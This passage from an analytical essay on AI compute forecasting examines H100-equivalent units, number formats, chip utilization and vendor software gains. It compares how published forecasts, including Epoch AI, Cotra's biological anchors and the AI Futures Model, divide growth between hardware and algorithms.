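Rubin's 8-bit peak is more than four times its 16-bit peak, so a million Rubin chips count as 4 million H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision or nearly 9 million at 8-bit. Someone who compared a 2024 estimate in 16-bit units with a 2027 estimate in 8-bit units could mistake this difference for growth in computing power.

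*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines the unit by "processing performance". This term often means operations multiplied by the number of bits, which would give Rubin 8.8, the same as the 8-bit method.

The conversion also assumes that every chip reaches the same utilization as an H100, so actual speeds can be higher or lower than it suggests. In NVIDIA's Megatron Core tests on DeepSeek-V3, the GB300 was 3.4 times as fast as the H100, although it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. On Llama 3.1 405B, the GB200 was only 2.2 times as fast as Hopper, although its peak speed is about 2.5 times as high. For this reason, Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy.

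Forecasts of future capacity make the same assumption. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that the electric power available to Anthropic and OpenAI will grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in a year, and projects about fourfold growth in H100-equivalents. Together, these figures imply that peak throughput per watt improves by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. If utilization on the newest chips started lower, delivered computing power would grow less than fourfold that year and catch up later.

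H100-equivalents leave out the cost of the chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that advanced Hopper chips offer about 70% of Blackwell's training performance per dollar. By that estimate, a Blackwell chip that counts as more than two H100s would deliver only about 1.4 times as much training performance per dollar as an advanced Hopper chip.

### A five-year projection

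The effect of vendor software on a forecast depends on the forecast's assumptions about utilization and number formats. According to Epoch AI, the combined peak throughput of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 per year, which includes growth in both spending and peak throughput per dollar. If that continued for five years, the peak throughput of newly sold chips would grow by a factor of $2.5^5 \approx 98$.

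With constant utilization, delivered throughput also grows 98-fold. If utilization instead starts at 34% and rises by a factor of 1.1 per year, the trend Epoch AI found, it reaches a practical ceiling of 54% in about five years. This multiplies the growth in throughput by 1.59.

A separate scenario adds one new number format. The format may double the datasheet peak, but the real gain is usually smaller, so the scenario uses a factor of 1.4. The GB200 gained about that much on Llama 3.1 405B when NVIDIA adopted NVFP4 and made other improvements.

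| Assumption | Growth over five years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant utilization | 98 | 2.50 |
| One new number format | 137 | 2.67 |
| Utilization rises to 54% | 155 | 2.74 |
| Utilization rises and one new format | 217 | 2.93 |
| Utilization gain counted twice, no new format | 246 | 3.01 |

Leaving out both software gains makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2.2, which is equivalent to about 10 months of growth in chip sales.

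Extending the average growth rates further can produce misleading forecasts. A new format speeds up training only once, so throughput grows 3.5-fold in the year developers adopt it and growth returns to 2.5-fold the next year. Rising utilization stops adding to growth when it reaches the ceiling. Without new software gains, growth over the following five years would again be 98-fold in all of these scenarios. A forecaster who extended the 2.93-fold annual rate would expect 217-fold growth and overestimate by the same factor of 2.2.

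In 2024 Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* sensibly reported the gain from an earlier format change, the move to 16-bit Tensor Core operations, separately from the trend in peak throughput. But a series of such one-time changes can look like a trend, even though few halvings of the number of bits remain.

The ceiling of 54% is an assumption, and software could exceed it. The absolute limit is 100%, so a chip that starts at 34% can speed up by at most

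$$\frac{100}{34} = \frac{54}{34} \times \frac{100}{54} \approx 1.59 \times 1.85 \approx 2.94$$

The H100 ran at 54% utilization at the end of 2024, so higher utilization could speed up the same operations in the same format by at most a factor of 1.85. Perfect utilization after five years would raise the projection only from 98-fold to 287-fold.

### Why inference can gain more

Inference gains of five or ten times are consistent with this limit. A chip that generates text for a few users spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so its utilization can be a few percent. A chip at 5% utilization could in principle run the same operations 20 times as fast. Speculative decoding uses some of that idle capacity.

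Other methods reduce the number of operations, and for these the limit doesn't apply at all. If a chip has peak $P$ and utilization $U$, and each request needs $c$ operations, it can serve

$$\text{requests per second} = \frac{P \times U}{c}$$

Utilization can't exceed 100%, but a better method can keep lowering $c$. In the case Epoch AI's inference index uses, a coding agent has 262,000 tokens of earlier work and 1,000 new ones. If the service has kept its results for the earlier tokens in memory, it processes only the 1,000 new tokens instead of all 263,000. This cuts the number of tokens to process by a factor of about 260, with no change in the chip's peak or utilization.

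A forecaster should count such a saving as an algorithmic gain, even if it comes in a vendor's library. But most estimates of $A$ won't include it, because they measure training operations. Inference software also matters for training forecasts. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so faster text generation speeds up that part of training.

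### How published forecasts divide the growth

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used the human brain as a guide to estimate when developers could afford the computation to train a human-level AI. Cotra treated hardware and algorithms separately, and assumed that hardware's "effective FLOP/s per dollar" would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. Epoch AI considered this a very good match for its own doubling time of 2.46 years, which it calculated from the peak performance listed on datasheets. If "effective" means operations that chips actually deliver, the two rates agree only if utilization stays constant.

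Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the compute needed for a given level of performance, so it doesn't count faster kernels. Its baseline rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5 times) per year comes from computer vision. The model multiplies this rate by a factor from an internal poll, because progress toward more general AI might be faster or slower.

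*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, simulates hardware research, which raises hardware efficiency, and software research, which raises algorithmic efficiency. Work on NVIDIA's kernels doesn't fit well into either category, because it gets more computation out of existing chips without changing them or reducing the operations a model needs.

The next table shows how three estimates divide growth in effective compute. The last column is calculated on a logarithmic scale.

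| Estimate | Growth in physical operations | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Physical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2018 | 300,000 | 25 | 80% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2014–2023 | 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 58% |
| Epoch AI's rates in 2026, per year | 5 | 10 (2 to 50) | 41% (29% to 70%) |

The table has no separate column for vendor software, which belongs mostly under physical operations. If utilization rises by a factor of 1.1 per year, that increase accounts for about 2% of the growth in effective compute at the rates in the last row. The uncertainty about algorithms is far larger. Over five years, growth by a factor of 2 per year compounds to 32, while growth by a factor of 50 per year compounds to about 300 million.

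Some forecasts use a single rate for effective compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organization Forethought, assumes that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold per year. It uses this rate to convert a possible efficiency gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude into 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress. If physical operations grow fivefold per year, tenfold total growth leaves a factor of only 2 for algorithms. If algorithms instead contribute a factor of 10, as Epoch AI guesses, the total would be 50, and the same efficiency gain would equal 3.5 to 9.4 years of progress.

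The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research. It uses effective compute too, but estimates the required amount by extrapolating from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, rather than from the brain. This makes leaving out vendor software less harmful. If rising utilization made estimates of past effective compute too low, the estimated requirement is too low as well, and the two errors partly cancel. They cancel less if utilization reaches a limit, because the future then differs from the period used to set the requirement.

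A missing factor of 2.2 probably has little effect on forecast dates, shifting them by roughly two and a half to four months if effective compute grows 10-fold to 50-fold per year. Eli Lifland, an AI Futures forecaster, made a much larger adjustment, moving his median for automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. New estimates of the main growth rates can matter even more. Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but with updated figures for compute and algorithms its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its timelines have since shortened slightly.
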